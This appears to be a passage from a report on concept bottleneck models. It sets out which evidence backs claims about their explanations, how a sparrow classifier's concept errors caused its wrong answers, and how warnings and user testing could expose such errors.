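| A value carries only what its label says | Leakage scores, the change in accuracy when concepts are rounded, and the best accuracy that the true concepts allow |
| The answer depends on the parts on display | The share of answers that stay the same when unlabelled routes carry a constant value |
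| Correcting a concept is safe | How often correcting one or several concepts makes the answer worse, including on noisy or unfamiliar data |
| The displayed structure is the real one | Whether the network recovers a known structure in simulated data, and whether it changes with the random start |
| The model needs less testing | Which outside tests it went through, and whether an opaque model would have faced the same ones |

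A model's average accuracy doesn't show users which of its concepts are unreliable. The sparrow classifier of Bogani and colleagues was 81% accurate on test photographs, but according to the dataset's labels, about 40% of the concepts it reported as present were absent, and it detected only 30% of the crested heads. When given the true concepts, its classification head labelled every test photograph correctly, so the wrong answers came from errors in the concepts. A user who knew that the model often missed crests would check for one before accepting an answer that depended on it.

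Few users will read a page of error rates, however. In the apartment experiment, the warning appeared next to the unusual apartment when people had to decide. A concept model could provide a similar warning by also computing its answer from the rounded concepts alone, with any unlabelled route held constant. If that answer differs from the model's actual prediction, the model could display a warning that the listed concepts do not account for the prediction.

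Developers would still need to test the display on people, with a comparison group that sees only the model's answer. The test should include enough cases that the model gets wrong to measure how many of those errors people catch. Asking people whether they understand the model is a poor substitute, since in Baer and colleagues' experiment participants' responses were informative only when the explanations were correct.
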